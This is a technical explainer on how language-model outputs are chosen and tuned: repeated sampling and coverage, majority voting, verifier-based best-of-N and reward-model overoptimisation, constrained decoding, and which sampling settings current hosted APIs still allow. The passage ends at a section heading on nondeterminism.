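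The formula holds for a single problem, and it gives too high a result if p is an average over many problems. If a model solves half the problems in a test 50 percent of the time and never solves the rest, its average is 25 percent. The formula then predicts 94 percent coverage after ten attempts, but the true figure can't exceed 50 percent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows the same error in real data. Llama 3 8B solved problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, 27 percent of the time on average, and the formula predicts 96 percent coverage in ten attempts from that average. Using each problem's own success rate gave only 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

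Even an accurate coverage figure overstates how often users get a correct reply, because they receive only one of the k replies. On the same problems, coverage eventually reached 98 percent, while the accuracy of a majority vote among the replies stayed at about 43 percent. For more than half the problems, at least one reply was correct but the vote chose a wrong one.

Coverage is a fair measure when a reliable automatic check exists. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 percent of the software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56 percent with 250 attempts. A developer benefits from the extra attempts only if the tests are good enough to recognise a correct fix.

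Some applications need every run to succeed, and by that measure success rates fall as the number of attempts grows. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters answered 65.7 percent of problems correctly with one sample. With 16 samples, at least one answer was correct on 91.1 percent of problems, but all 16 were correct on only 13.9 percent.

### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no scorer:

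1. Sample N replies, each containing some reasoning and a final answer aᵢ.
2. Extract the final answers and ignore the reasoning.
3. Return the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), the number of replies that gave it.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K from 56.5 percent under greedy decoding to 74.4 percent. This required generating about 40 times as many output tokens. Batching keeps the user from waiting 40 times as long, but the server still does most of the extra computation.

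Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the software breaks ties at random. The vote returns each answer with these probabilities:

| Answer | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.613 | 1 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.276 | 0.258 | 0 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.164 | 0.130 | 0 |

Voting improves accuracy if A is correct but reduces it if B is correct, and in that case more samples reduce it further. With five samples, B appears at least once 83 percent of the time, but the vote returns it only 26 percent of the time.

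Voting selects the most common answer among the samples. With enough samples, its accuracy on a test approaches the share of problems for which the model's most likely answer is correct. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting converges to a limit that depends only on the model's distribution over answers. Weighting each vote by a reward model's score raises this limit if the scores are better than random.

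Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on many individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of the graduate-level science test. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent because a few large gains outweighed many losses. Accuracy fell on 56.6 percent of the questions, in one case by 47 points. Agreement among the samples poorly predicted when voting would help. Even where Qwen's samples agreed most, the top answer was correct only 52.5 percent of the time. The models tested were small and scored not far above guessing, so the losses are probably rarer for stronger models.

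### Minimum Bayes risk

Counting votes works only if equivalent answers look the same. Minimum Bayes risk decoding extends the idea to free text by choosing the reply with the lowest average dissimilarity d to the others:

ŷ = argminᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Suppose four samples name the author of *The Origin of Species* as "Charles Darwin", "Darwin", "Charles Robert Darwin" and "Alfred Russel Wallace". An exact vote is a four-way tie. If similarity is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two replies, and d is 1 minus similarity, the average similarities to the other three are:

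| Reply | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Charles Darwin | 0.39 |
| Charles Robert Darwin | 0.33 |
| Darwin | 0.28 |
| Alfred Russel Wallace | 0 |

The method returns "Charles Darwin". If d is 0 for identical answers and 1 for all others, the method reduces to majority voting, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out. Like voting, it picks a wrong reply when a large group of the samples are wrong in similar ways. The number of comparisons grows with the square of N, so 100 samples make 4,950 pairs, which takes a lot of computation if another neural network has to measure each similarity.

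### Best-of-N with a verifier or reward model

Best-of-N sampling scores each reply separately and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which replies people prefer or which are correct. If the scorer is a verifier that only accepts or rejects replies, such as a set of software tests, the system returns one of the accepted replies.

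Iyengar derives what a user gets from an accept-or-reject verifier on a given problem. Let τ be the chance that it accepts a correct reply and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the software picks at random among the accepted replies and fails when there are none, the chance of success is

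(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and the first is the chance that an accepted reply is correct. With p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this gives:

| Samples | Coverage | Success with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 65.8% |
| 100 | about 100% | 69.2% |

The limit is a / s, or 69.2 percent, however many samples the developer generates. Only lowering f can raise it to 100 percent. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) gives proof checkers as an example of verifiers that never accept a wrong solution, unlike unit tests and language models acting as judges.

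With a single sample, the verifier in the example does harm because it sometimes rejects the only correct reply. Iyengar found the same effect with an agent that repairs software, where filtering single attempts through a language-model verifier lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In one set of answers to mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, and using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change added 4.8 points with 64 samples. A verifier may also need retesting when the model it checks changes. On HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the basic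 tests, compared with 31 percent of those by GPT-4o, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler.

### How selection exploits an imperfect scorer

A reply can have the highest score in a pool because it is the best or because the scorer overrates it. Larger pools contain more extreme scoring errors. If the score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, only half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that noise of this kind slows improvement but never reverses it, so a decline in quality needs another explanation.

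One possibility is that wrong replies have more variable scores than correct ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model both groups' scores as normal distributions, with means μ and standard deviations σ. If correct replies (c) score higher on average but wrong ones (w) vary more, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

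N* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

Suppose the scores of correct replies have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong replies have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Then N* is e², or about 7. If the wrong replies' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, N* is e⁸, or about 3,000. The approximation is poor for small N, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to the spread of the scores. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 replies for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs and found that wrong replies' scores often had the larger variance.

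Gao and colleagues measured the decline directly. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and selected replies with the smaller ones. As N grew, the score from the large model rose and then fell. It followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence measures how far the selected replies' distribution has moved from the base model's, as the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the selected replies. The curve peaks at d = α / 2β. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula with N up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but no people rated the replies, so the height of the peak for human readers is unknown.

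The divergence has a simple upper bound. Rank all possible replies by score and let u, between 0 and 1, be a reply's position in the ranking. A single draw has a uniform u, and the best of N has density N × uᴺ⁻¹. The average of log u under this density is −1/N, so

KL = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and for N = 60,000 it gives only 10 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has only two equally likely replies, for example, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever N is. The formula is accurate when the same reply is unlikely to appear twice in the pool.

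A small divergence doesn't guarantee good replies. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, generated up to 512 replies per question with Llama 3.2 3B and compared three ways of choosing. One used a reward model. Another used a penalty for replies whose internal features in the reward model were unlike those of typical replies, and the last combined the two. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by accuracy at N = 512, in percent:

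| Test | Reward model | Both | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On the last two tests, choosing the most typical reply worked better than any of the methods that used the reward model. The penalty transferred well to other tasks, even though Yu and colleagues had trained it only on GSM8K questions.

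The rise and fall is not inevitable in practice, although *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. Yano and colleagues also derive conditions under which accuracy keeps rising, and some scorers still select well over the range developers use. In Iyengar's data, selecting by a score that combined many judges and reward models gave 86 to 93 percent on MATH-500 with 4 to 64 samples. The same score reached only about 43 percent on GPQA, less than a single judge call. Developers therefore need labelled examples from their own task to choose a scorer and N.

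### Searching over reasoning steps

Best-of-N spends as many tokens on a solution that goes wrong in the first line as on one that goes wrong in the last. Step-level beam search scores partial solutions instead:

1. Sample several possible first steps.
2. Score each partial solution, for example with a reward model trained to judge reasoning steps.
3. Keep the k best and sample m continuations of each.
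4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

With k = 4 and m = 4, each round generates 16 steps, so the search produces about as many tokens as 16 complete solutions of the same length. It also needs 16 scores per round, while scoring 16 complete solutions takes only 16 in total. Tree search keeps some of the branches this search would discard and can return to them if the current ones turn out badly, which takes more memory and makes the running time harder to predict.

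Beirami and colleagues note that choosing the best block of text at each stage generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples. But the scorer has to score unfinished text, and each round is another chance for it to pick a step it overrates. Dalal and colleagues' experiments with beams of reasoning steps showed that the model's own probabilities are a poor scorer for this purpose.

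*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) generates a single reasoning path first and then branches from it, without scoring each step. This used substantially fewer tokens than fully separate attempts, with comparable accuracy. However, an error in the shared part affects every branch.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use extra computation to draw a single, more probable reply. They aim to sample from the model's distribution over whole replies, with each probability raised to a power α and rescaled. A low temperature instead sharpens each token's distribution separately.

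In the helicopter example, the model gave the wrong translation, "an autogyro", a probability of 0.4, and three correct translations starting with "a" 0.2 each. Sharpening whole replies with α = 2 squares these probabilities, giving 0.16 for the autogyro and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the others, so the autogyro's share rises to 57 percent. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares the first token's probabilities, 0.4 for "an" and 0.6 for "a", so the autogyro's share falls to 31 percent. Sharpening whole replies favours openings that lead to a few very probable continuations. In this example that favours the wrong translation, but Karan and Du argue that it helps with reasoning, because a tempting wrong step often leads to many improbable continuations.

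Nobody can list all the replies, so the algorithm approximates the target. It generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and regenerates everything after it. It then accepts the new version x′ in place of the old x with probability

min(1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)])

where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. After ten such attempts, it adds the next block.

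With α = 4, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 74.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 49.6 percent under ordinary sampling, 69.0 percent at a low temperature and 78.5 percent after reinforcement learning on similar problems. Most of the gain over ordinary sampling came from the low temperature, which requires no extra computation. The last 5.8 points required 8.84 times as many tokens. A majority vote over nine samples would use about as many tokens and is the obvious comparison, but Karan and Du's main comparison doesn't include one. A vote can't be taken on programs or essays, though, and on the programming test HumanEval the method raised Phi-3.5-mini's score from 58.5 percent at a low temperature to 73.2 percent.

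### What repeated sampling adds to reasoning models

Models trained to reason already use many tokens per attempt and make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer for voting to correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. Thinking made wrong answers more alike, and therefore harder to outvote. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38 to 51 percent.

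Across eight models, voting among eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. The reasoning models had less room to improve because they started at about 95 percent, and voting eliminated about a quarter of the errors in both groups. When an application is already this accurate, one extra point usually doesn't justify generating eight times as many tokens.

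Harder problems leave more room. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives these results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI:

| Test | One sample | Majority vote, many samples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 78.9% | 90.0% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 58.9% | 76.0% |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 33.8% | 50.0% |

Getting most of this gain takes far fewer tokens than getting all of it. On HMMT, a mathematics competition, meeting the strictest accuracy target took 1.8 million tokens, about five times as many as meeting the loosest.

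Software can save tokens by dropping attempts in which the model's token probabilities suggest low confidence, or by stopping once the vote is clear. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports that its stricter version typically used 19 to 96 percent fewer tokens than majority voting at the same accuracy, though it couldn't match the vote's accuracy for several combinations of model and test. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of confidence-weighting method, model and test, and found no significant improvement in accuracy over a plain vote in any of them. Confidence therefore seems more useful for saving tokens than for finding better answers.

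A model can also use extra tokens to revise its own work. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested such methods on small models and found that none beat repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. For larger reasoning models, *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the advantage of separate attempts mainly to wider exploration, because a model that sees its earlier attempts tries fewer new approaches.

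Voting discards useful reasoning in attempts that end with a wrong answer. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) describes an alternative in which the model receives all the attempts in a new prompt and writes a final answer. This can recover a correct solution that no single attempt completed, but 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each add 160,000 tokens to the prefill. The model can also replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one, so *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts these "regressions" separately from "rescues", where the model corrects a wrong majority answer. A method with 30 rescues and 28 regressions has almost the same accuracy as the vote, but it gives 28 users a wrong answer where the vote would have given them the right one.

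## Choosing settings for a task: accuracy, factual error and output format

No single decoding method suits every application, partly because a wrong answer matters far more in a company's accounts than in a list of story ideas. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, compared 14 methods on tasks ranging from programming to fiction. They concluded that the best choice depends on the task, the model, and whether the developer cares most about quality, robustness or speed.

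Developers therefore have to test settings on their own task. They also have fewer settings to test than in 2024, because several commercial services no longer let them change the temperature or truncation.

### A procedure

1. Name the failure that matters most, and decide how to count it.
2. Start from the settings that the model's maker recommends.
3. Vary one setting at a time, on examples from the task itself.
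4. Generate several replies per example with each setting, and compare the averages.

In a single run, sampling can make one setting look better by luck. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024), which tested several models on seven common benchmarks, argues that evaluations shouldn't ignore this variation.

The size of the problem is easy to estimate. Let pᵢ be the chance of a correct reply to example i, and v the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all examples. If two settings are equally good on every one of n examples, and the developer generates k replies per example with each, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of

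√(2v / (n × k))

Suppose a model always gets 90 percent of the examples right and gets the other 10 percent right half the time. Then v is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. With 200 examples and one reply each, the standard error of the difference between two settings is 1.6 percentage points, so two identical settings will often appear to differ by a point or two. With five replies per example, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. Extra replies don't show whether the result holds for other kinds of example, so the 200 need to be varied.

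When a developer tries many settings, the best score is partly luck, so the developer should confirm the best-scoring setting on new examples. A setting that works well for one task can also work poorly for another. When Shi and colleagues used one temperature for all their tests instead of the best one for each, the average score of Llama 2 7B fell by 11.59 percent. For the chat version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, it fell by 3.90 percent.

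If an application chooses its answer by a vote among several replies, its settings should be tested with the same kind of vote. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the chat model's single replies scored best at a temperature of 0.5. A vote among 20 replies scored 34.04 percent at 0.5 and 36.92 percent at 0.9, because voting benefits from more varied replies.

### Extracting data

Suppose a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines to extract the supplier, date and total from each invoice. The worst failure is a plausible but wrong total, because the accounting software will accept it. A reply with broken formatting matters less, since a program can detect it and try again. The developer therefore counts the two kinds of failure separately, on 200 invoices that staff have already entered by hand.

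The developer tests the model maker's recommended temperature of 0.7 against 0.3 and 0, keeping everything else fixed and generating five replies per invoice. If 3.1 percent of totals are wrong at 0.7, 1.8 percent at 0.3 and 1.7 percent at 0, the first improvement is probably real, but the second is too small to distinguish from chance. If the remaining errors are the same in all five replies, lowering the temperature further won't fix them. The developer should look at those invoices and change the prompt, the model or the quality of the scans.

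The test set should include invoices with missing information. If the output format requires a date, the model has to supply one even when the invoice has none. Allowing an empty value lets the model answer correctly in these cases.

### Writing stories

Generated stories can be incoherent or too similar to one another. If ten stories from the same prompt are all about a lonely lighthouse keeper, each may be good, but the set lacks variety. The developer therefore has to compare the stories from each prompt with one another as well as rate them individually.

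To choose a temperature for story writing, a developer can write 40 prompts and generate five stories from each at the recommended temperature, a slightly higher one and a slightly lower one. Readers who don't know which setting produced which story mark those they would reject. The developer can then choose the temperature that gives the most variety at a tolerable rejection rate. The test stories should be as long as the intended output, because a small risk per token can spoil a long text even if it rarely spoils a paragraph.

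Shi and colleagues measured open-ended writing with MAUVE, a score of up to 100 for how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing. It doesn't measure whether people would enjoy reading the texts. On news articles, the original Llama 2 7B scored 40.1 with greedy decoding and 95.2 with top-p, mainly because greedy decoding produced so much repetition. The chat version had a smaller gap, scoring 58.3 with greedy decoding and 76.8 with top-p. On passages from books, the chat version scored 94.9 with beam search and 91.5 with top-p, so sampling isn't always necessary for natural-looking text.

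If a service doesn't offer a temperature setting, the developer can vary the prompts instead, for example by giving each request a different narrator or opening event.

### Mathematics, code and factual answers

The table shows some of Shi and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B, in percent. MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and FActScore is the share of individual facts in a reply that are correct. Each result uses the method's best setting for that test.

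| Model and test | Greedy | Beam search | Temperature | Top-p | Mirostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, GSM8K | 13.9 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Chat, GSM8K | 24.8 | 28.8 | 25.5 | 24.3 | 23.2 |
| Original, MBPP | 17.8 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Chat, MBPP | 17.2 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 16.0 |
| Chat, FActScore | 44.7 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 44.1 |

The choice of method mattered much less for the chat model, which Shi and colleagues attribute partly to the model's greater certainty. Its average next-token entropy on GSM8K was 0.27, compared with 1.05 for the original model, so sampling had fewer plausible alternatives to choose from. The differences were smaller still for the 70-billion-parameter chat model, with all 14 methods scoring between 48.8 and 53.9 percent on GSM8K. Moving from the small chat model to the large one raised the greedy score from 24.8 to 51.9 percent, far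 more than any change of decoding method did.

The comparison slightly favors temperature sampling over greedy decoding, because temperature sampling had nine settings and so nine chances to score well by chance, while greedy decoding has no setting to tune. It also provides little evidence about top-p at low temperatures, because the study didn't combine methods. The best temperature was often 0.1 or 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding.

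Quantized models need to be tested separately. With 8-bit weights, the GSM8K score of the original 13-billion-parameter model barely changed under greedy decoding, from 28.8 to 28.4 percent, but it fell from 30.1 to 16.5 percent with eta-sampling. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to numerically unstable calculations in eta-sampling. That explanation is probably incomplete, since the coarser 4-bit version scored 26.4 percent with the same method.

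Later work on small models found broadly similar results. In the min-p researchers' tests, Llama 3.1 8B lost almost ten points on GSM8K when the temperature rose from 0 to 1. But Zenn and Geiping found that settings that produce more probable answers don't reliably produce more accurate ones. A low temperature is a sensible starting point for short answers from a model that doesn't reason at length, but it is unlikely to improve accuracy by more than a few points over a moderate temperature.

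### Why reasoning models need different settings

A low temperature can cause problems for models that generate long reasoning. In experiments, Pipis and colleagues found that such models can loop under greedy decoding, especially small models on hard problems. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3, a large commercial model, and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Google says it recommends the default because it optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for that setting.

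This goes against the habit of setting the temperature to zero whenever accuracy matters. Developers can check for looping by counting the replies that reach the length limit. If many reach it at a low temperature but few do at the recommended one, the model is probably looping, and raising the limit would only make the loops more expensive.

### Why greedy decoding doesn't remove factual errors

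Greedy decoding prevents errors caused by drawing an unlikely token, but not errors that occur when the most probable token is false. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and assigns "Sydney" a probability of 0.5, "Canberra" 0.4 and "Melbourne" 0.1. Sampling produces the right answer 40 percent of the time, while greedy decoding always produces "Sydney".

Greedy decoding can still be more accurate on average. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.8 for 70 out of 100 questions. For the other 30, it has a probability of 0.3 and one false answer has 0.6. Sampling gets 65 questions right on average. Greedy decoding gets 70 right, but it gets the same 30 wrong every time.

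Such consistency can be misleading. Ten greedy replies to the Australian question would all be "Sydney", while ten sampled replies would almost never all agree (the chance is about 0.1 percent), which would at least reveal the model's uncertainty. The problem is worse for obscure facts. If a model spreads its probability over 40 possible birth years, the most likely year may have a probability of only 4 percent, but the sentence containing it is worded as confidently as any other.

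Shi and colleagues conclude that deterministic methods produce fewer false statements than sampling. Their three best FActScores came from deterministic methods, but greedy decoding, which is also deterministic, scored lower than four of the six sampling methods. More than half the facts were wrong with every method, so checking replies against documents or using a model with better knowledge is likely to help more than changing the temperature.

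### DoLa: comparing layers of the model

Some decoding methods try to pick out true tokens instead of probable ones. DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the model's final distribution with a preliminary one from an earlier layer. The software can compute next-token probabilities from an intermediate layer as well as from the last. DoLa selects an earlier layer at each step from a set that the developer specifies, and favours tokens that have gained most since then:

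score(x) = log p_final(x) − log p_early(x)

DoLa is based on the hypothesis that common associations are already strong in the earlier layers, while factual knowledge has more influence in the later ones. Suppose "Sydney" has a probability of 0.6 in the earlier layer and 0.5 in the last, while "Canberra" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. "Sydney" scores −0.18 and "Canberra" scores 1.39, so DoLa picks "Canberra". A nonsensical token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand would score even higher, so the software first removes tokens with a low probability in the last layer.

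Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa improves factuality, but it did poorly in Shi and colleagues' broader comparison. With the original Llama 2 7B, it raised the GSM8K score from 13.9 to 15.4 percent but lowered the BLEU score for German-to-English translation from 28.8 to 25.5. With the chat version, the FActScore fell from 44.7 under greedy decoding to 36.4, the lowest of all the methods. On AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, its replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 55.4 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for greedy decoding.

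Shi and colleagues found that the chat model often failed to end its replies properly with DoLa. This may be because the end-of-sequence token is already probable in the earlier layer, so subtracting that layer's score makes the token less likely to be chosen. DoLa may work better with other models or layers, but these results are a good reason to test whole replies before adopting it. It also requires access to the model's internal layers, which most hosted services don't provide.

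### Forcing a format

Constrained decoding guarantees a reply's format. The developer supplies a formal description of the allowed output, such as a JSON schema that lists the fields and their types, or a grammar for a programming language. At every step, the software does the following:

1. Work out which tokens could continue the text without breaking the rules.
2. Mask the others by setting their probabilities to zero.
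3. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, pick a token, and continue.

If the reply must be a number, for instance, the software masks every letter. A finished reply always has the right format, but a reply that reaches the length limit may be incomplete.

Masking can change which valid reply is most likely. Suppose a program sorts customer complaints using only the labels "late delivery" and "lost parcel". For the first word, the model gives "late" a probability of 0.7 and "lost" 0.3. After "late", it gives "fee" 0.9 and "delivery" 0.1. After "lost", it gives "parcel" 0.9 and an invalid word 0.1.

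| Label | Without constraints | Among valid replies only | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| late fee | 0.63 | – | – |
| lost parcel | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| late delivery | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| lost, then an invalid word | 0.03 | – | – |

Among valid replies, the model gives "lost parcel" almost four times the probability of "late delivery". With masking, "late delivery" becomes the more likely reply. Both first words are allowed, so the software doesn't change their probabilities. It masks "fee" only after the reply has started with "late", when the first word can no longer be changed.

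In general, let Zₜ be the total probability of the legal tokens at step t. Masking gives a valid reply y the probability

p(y | x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

while the conditional distribution gives it

p(y | x) / P(valid)

The two agree only if the product of the Z values is the same for every valid reply. Here the product is 0.1 for "late delivery" and 0.9 for "lost parcel". A very low Z is a warning that the model was about to generate something the developer hadn't planned for.

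Generating replies without constraints and discarding the invalid ones gives exact samples from the conditional distribution. In this example, 34 percent of replies are valid, so getting a valid one takes about three attempts on average. Beam search can also find "lost parcel", as long as it ranks sequences by their original probabilities and not the rescaled ones. Neither method helps if the complaint is about a late fee. The developer needs to add that label, or at least one for "other".

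Constraints can raise or lower accuracy. They prevent failures caused only by a missing bracket, but a perfectly formatted reply can still contain the wrong total. The right comparison is with retrying invalid replies. Suppose that, without constraints, 96 percent of replies are valid and 95 percent of those are correct. Retrying each invalid reply once raises the share of correct replies from 91.2 to 94.8 percent and adds only 4 percent more requests. In this case, constrained replies would have to be correct about 95 percent of the time for constraints to be worth using for accuracy alone.

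Describing the format in the prompt as well reduces the risk, because it makes legal tokens more probable and leaves the mask less to change. Putting the explanation field before the answer field also helps. Each token depends only on the ones before it, so if the answer field comes first, the model has to generate the answer before it can write out any reasoning. A model that generates its reasoning first, before the visible answer, avoids this problem if the constraint applies only to the visible answer.

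### Which settings commercial services still offer

People who run an open-weight model themselves can use any of these methods. Users of the leading hosted models have far less choice.

| Model | Temperature and truncation | Control over reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Omit | Five effort levels |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Remove | Effort levels, but not "none" |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Remove unless effort is "none" | Effort levels, including "none" |
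| Gemini 3.6 Flash | The service ignores custom values | Thinking level |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and notes that some values return an error. The previous model had the same restriction. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for Amazon cloud customers, lists the permitted values for that model as a temperature of 1.0 or none and a top-p of 0.99 or none.

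According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers should remove temperature and top-p unless the reasoning effort is "none", an option available in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. At other effort levels, they must also remove the options that return token probabilities, so they can't use those to measure how certain the model was. The guide doesn't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. According to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the earlier GPT-5.2 also accepted both sampling settings when its effort was "none", but reasoning models generally accepted neither.

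Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in the Gemini API on July 21, 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model ignores custom values for these settings but returns an error for frequency and presence penalties. Ignoring a setting is riskier for developers than rejecting it, because a request with a temperature of zero still succeeds and the developer may believe the setting worked. Developers can test this by sending the same open-ended prompt several times at a very low temperature and several times at a very high one, then comparing how much the replies vary at each.

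Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests using the thinking level and a response schema to control determinism instead. These aren't equivalent to a low temperature. A schema limits which replies are possible, but it doesn't make the model choose the same one each time. If the schema allows any number in the "total" field, two runs can return different totals. Gemini 3.7 Flash also rejects requests for several candidate replies, so an application that votes among replies has to send a separate request for each.

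Formatting controls remain widely available. OpenAI offers JSON schemas, custom grammars and a format for valid Python code. Anthropic offers structured outputs and strict tool use, which makes the model's calls to outside programs match a schema. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use either on Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic tells them to validate the output in their own code.

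A provider can replace the model behind a carefully tested configuration. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and on October 8 began automatically sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer who tuned a prompt for 3.7 Flash in September needed to test it again within weeks.

### Effort levels

An effort level controls how much a model thinks and, on some models, how much it writes and how often it uses tools. Unlike temperature, it doesn't sharpen or flatten the next-token distribution. A low level shortens the reasoning, but two runs at that level can still differ.

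Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic recommended low effort for simple classification and quick lookups, and high effort for complex reasoning and difficult coding. The developer would therefore start the invoice task at low effort and raise it only if the number of wrong totals fell by enough to justify the cost. Thinking tokens and visible output tokens both cost $40 per million on Claude Fable 5.2. If each invoice takes 300 output tokens at low effort and 3,000 at high effort, the output for 10,000 invoices costs $120 at low effort and $1,200 at high effort.

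A higher effort level also needs a higher length limit, because thinking counts toward the limit. Asking Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating no longer avoids this, because in Anthropic's tests such prompts didn't stop the model from thinking at medium effort or above.

The same effort level can mean different amounts of thinking in different models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model tends to think more per turn than Claude Opus 5 at the same level, especially at xhigh and max. Google describes Gemini 3's thinking levels as relative allowances, not strict token limits. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so a developer who switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without setting a level also raises the effort. Anthropic advises setting the level explicitly and repeating the tests after switching models.

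## Why the same request can give different replies

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but on real hardware it often gives different replies even when the model, prompt and settings stay the same.

The usual cause is rounding. Computers round the result of every addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. That order can change with the number of requests in the batch or with what is already in the KV cache, which shifts the logits. If the top two logits are nearly tied, the shift can swap their order, so the model picks a different token and the rest of the reply follows from it.

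### From a rounded sum to a different token

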